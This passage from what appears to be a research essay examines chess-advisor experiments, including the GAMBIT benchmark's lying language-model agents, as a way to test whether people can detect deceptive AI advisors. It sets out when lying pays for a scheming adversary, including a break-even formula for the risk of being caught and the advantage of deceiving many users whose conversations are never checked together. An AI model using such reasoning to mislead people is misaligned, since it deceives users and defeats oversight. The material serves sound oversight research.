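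*Open consultancy* discusses the same choice for question answering. In the usual experiment, the researcher makes an AI argue for an answer picked at random. The post argues that even an AI that may be scheming can be allowed to choose its own answer, provided its training makes its answers and justifications as convincing as possible. That seems to depend on true answers generally being easier to defend. An adversary in chess looks for positions where a bad move is easier to defend than a good one, and each game gives it dozens of positions to search.

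To estimate how much more misleading the advisor would be if it chose its losing moves for their arguments, an experimenter could have the program write a justification for every losing move that passes the filters, ask a pilot group which is most convincing, and show that move and its justification to new players. The estimate is the increase in how often players accept the advice, compared with moves chosen by the ordinary rule.

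### One attempt or many

The differences described so far all make a built advisor weaker than a capable adversary, but an experimenter also has advantages that a real system may lack. If the first version of the advisor fools nobody, the experimenter can rewrite the texts, change the rule and recruit new players. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* quotes an argument that people who test attacks can learn from a failure and try again, while an AI that is caught is probably much worse off and may not remember what went wrong.

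Retrying can also mislead the experimenter. Suppose ten versions of an advisor each fool 20% of players. If each version is tested on 20 players, the best of the ten will more often than not appear to fool at least 35%. An experimenter who reports only that version will overstate the danger. To avoid this, the experimenter can settle on one design, test it on new players, and count only the first lie each player sees.

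The cost of being caught also changes what a sensible adversary does. If a successful lie is worth 1 and a failed one costs *c*, lying pays only when the chance of success *p* satisfies

$$p > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

If the adversary would lose as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding, it benefits from lying only when the lie has more than a 50% chance of success. If it would lose four times as much, the chance must be above 80%, and in the example with 40 positions it would never lie. A player who can dismiss an advisor after one proven lie may therefore get honest advice from an adversary, at least until a better opportunity arrives. An experimenter can test this by letting some players dismiss the advisor and making others keep it to the end.

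This protection is weaker when the system advises many people. It can try to mislead each of them, and failing with one does it little harm unless people compare their experiences or someone checks all the conversations together.

### Why failing is more informative than resisting

A capable adversary could recommend the same moves as the built advisor, at the same moments and in the same words, so it should do at least as well with the same players and the same number of attempts. If players lose many games by following a crude advisor, that is strong evidence that a capable one could mislead them too, but a capable one might still succeed against players who resist the crude one.

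In the 40-position example, rejecting randomly placed lies is only weak evidence that a player is sturdy. The player with the four vulnerable positions rejects a randomly placed lie 90.5% of the time, while a sturdier player who accepts 5% of lies in every position rejects it 95% of the time. One rejection therefore multiplies the odds that the player is sturdy by 95/90.5, or 1.05, and 20 rejections at random positions multiply them by only about 2.6. A single rejected lie in one of the four vulnerable positions would multiply them by 1.9.

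Miller and colleagues warn that developers who outsmart a chess advisor might mistakenly believe they could safely handle a far more powerful system. They also say that their design gives no useful practice against a system that can manipulate people into acting against their own interests.

A real system might not be trying to make the player lose. Miller and colleagues suggest testing advisors whose goals only partly conflict with the player's, such as one that aims only to get the opponent's queen captured at some point. Such an advisor might give excellent advice on most moves, and the result of the game would not reveal its other aim.

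A player's failure is strong evidence only if the advisor's lies caused it. Players also make mistakes on their own, and an honest advisor who plays badly can mislead them. An experiment therefore needs comparison groups of players with no advisor and players with a weak but honest one.

### A liar among four voters

The chess experiment by Le Mercier and colleagues, which produced the GAMBIT benchmark, includes a weak honest advisor for this reason. Its four language-model agents voted on moves that Stockfish offered them without its scores, and each setting used the same 20 openings.

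The table adds the ordinary liar to the stronger liars, whose strategies the researchers had tuned to do more damage. The ordinary liar also argued for a weak move, but not the worst one. The weak honest agent was a weaker language model that was not trying to deceive.

| Who chose the moves | Median final score | Mean final score | Moves losing over 200 centipawns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 0 | −8 | 4.0% |
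| Four honest agents | +198 | +271 | 0.8% |
| Three honest agents and a weak honest one | +91 | +87 | 2.0% |
| Three honest agents and a liar | −116 | −90 | 3.3% |
| Three honest agents and a stronger liar | −284.5 | −59 | 5.0% |

Lichess's curve gives the median position a 67% chance of winning with four honest agents, 58% with the weak agent, 39% with the liar and 26% with the stronger liar.

Playing alone against a Stockfish set to 1320, the weak agent did as badly as a program that picked among the offered moves at random. Yet the group lost only 107 centipawns by including it, compared with 314 for the ordinary liar. A joint test of four measures, including the final score and the rate of large errors, found no significant difference between the group with the weak agent and the group of four good ones, while both groups with a liar differed clearly from the group of four good ones.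 So bad chess alone does not explain the harm the liars did.

The ranking of the two liars is less certain. With the stronger liars, the group had a lower median but a slightly higher mean, although it also made more large errors.

These liars had no engine and had to judge the moves themselves, so they may sometimes have argued for a good move by accident. A liar with Stockfish's scores would probably do more damage.

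Other features of the experiment favoured the liar. A randomly chosen agent played the liar on each turn, and the agents remembered nothing from earlier turns, so nobody could learn to distrust a particular colleague. The liar could lie on every move without losing trust, so the experiment cannot show how much an adversary gains by waiting to lie.

Le Mercier and colleagues also ran games in which the agents were told that one of them might be a liar. The median rose from −116 to +72 with the ordinary liar and from −284.5 to +145 with the stronger one. When no liar was present, the warning lowered the median from +198 to +46.5 because the agents began to accuse one another. The warned games also differed in that the liar always had to start by criticising one of the better moves. Still, volunteers in an oversight experiment usually know that an advisor may be lying, while users of a real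 system may not suspect it, which is another way experiments could make people look safer than they are.

### Telling strong honest advisors from weak ones

One proposal is to leave out the lies at first and measure how well people can tell a stronger honest advisor from a weaker one. A player would start with the help of an engine near their own strength, then use a series of stronger engines, each about 300 rating points above the last. Finally, the player would get two of the engines at once without knowing which was better. In one version, the player would see only the engines' moves and scores. In another, they would also see the engines' lines of play. In a third, they could use the engines freely and even play one against the other.

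If players can tell the two engines apart, they should do about as well as they did with the stronger engine alone. If they are guessing, they should end up about halfway between the two engines when many small differences add up to decide games, and closer to the weaker one when a few blunders decide most games.

How much a player can learn from a single recommendation also depends on whether many moves or a few critical ones decide the game. Ratings from 800 to 3500 cover about ten steps of 300 points. If a game were the sum of 30 equally important moves, one move would show only 1/√30 of the difference between two engines, and the ten steps would shrink to fewer than two. Almost any two engines would then be hard to tell apart by a single move. If a few critical moves decide the game, players could see no difference on most moves but occasionally see a clear one.

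Players who can't tell an 1800-rated advisor from a 2700-rated one will probably not recognise a skilled liar either, and their failure would reflect limited chess skill rather than susceptibility to deception. They might even prefer the weaker advisor because it agrees with them more often. This problem is especially relevant to an advisor built from a human-move model, because its lies are the mistakes a sincere amateur would make. An experimenter could test whether the lying adds any harm by comparing this advisor with a weak honest one that makes errors of the same size at the same rate.

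### Late liars and quick verdicts

Capable systems may also be bad at deceiving people. Stockfish plays chess far better than any person but has no model of what people find convincing. AI systems might likewise become good at research or programming before they become good at reading and deceiving people. In that case, an advisor built with human-move models and tested texts could be more deceptive than the first powerful systems that people need to supervise.

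Evidence from language models counts against relying on built-in errors as a stand-in for an adversary that chooses them. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, people followed language-model advisors 83% of the time and human advisors 65% of the time, and a good record helped the models more than the humans. The researchers had assigned the answers these models argued for, so the result shows skill at persuasion, not at choosing what to lie about. But the trivia assistant of Musaffar and colleagues did choose when to lie, and it harmed the teams despite having only limited data about them.

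Mistakes show up faster in chess than in most real work. A bad move often loses material within a few turns, and an engine can settle any dispute afterwards. Jones and colleagues list reasons why people seldom get such feedback on an AI's advice. People tend to ask about things they don't know, the results of financial or career advice may take years, many other causes affect the outcome, and some questions never get a definite answer. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* makes a similar point about research, where it takes a great deal of human labour to tell good work from work that an AI has learned to make look good.

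Players may learn to distrust a liar much faster in chess than they would elsewhere. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, students without feedback accepted a constant liar's last false answer more than twice as often as students who had seen the correct answers along the way. But people doing real work, unlike a chess player with a clock running, can take weeks, consult colleagues and run their own tests. An experimenter can delay or withhold the engine's verdict for some players, and give others more time and a second board on which to try out the advice.
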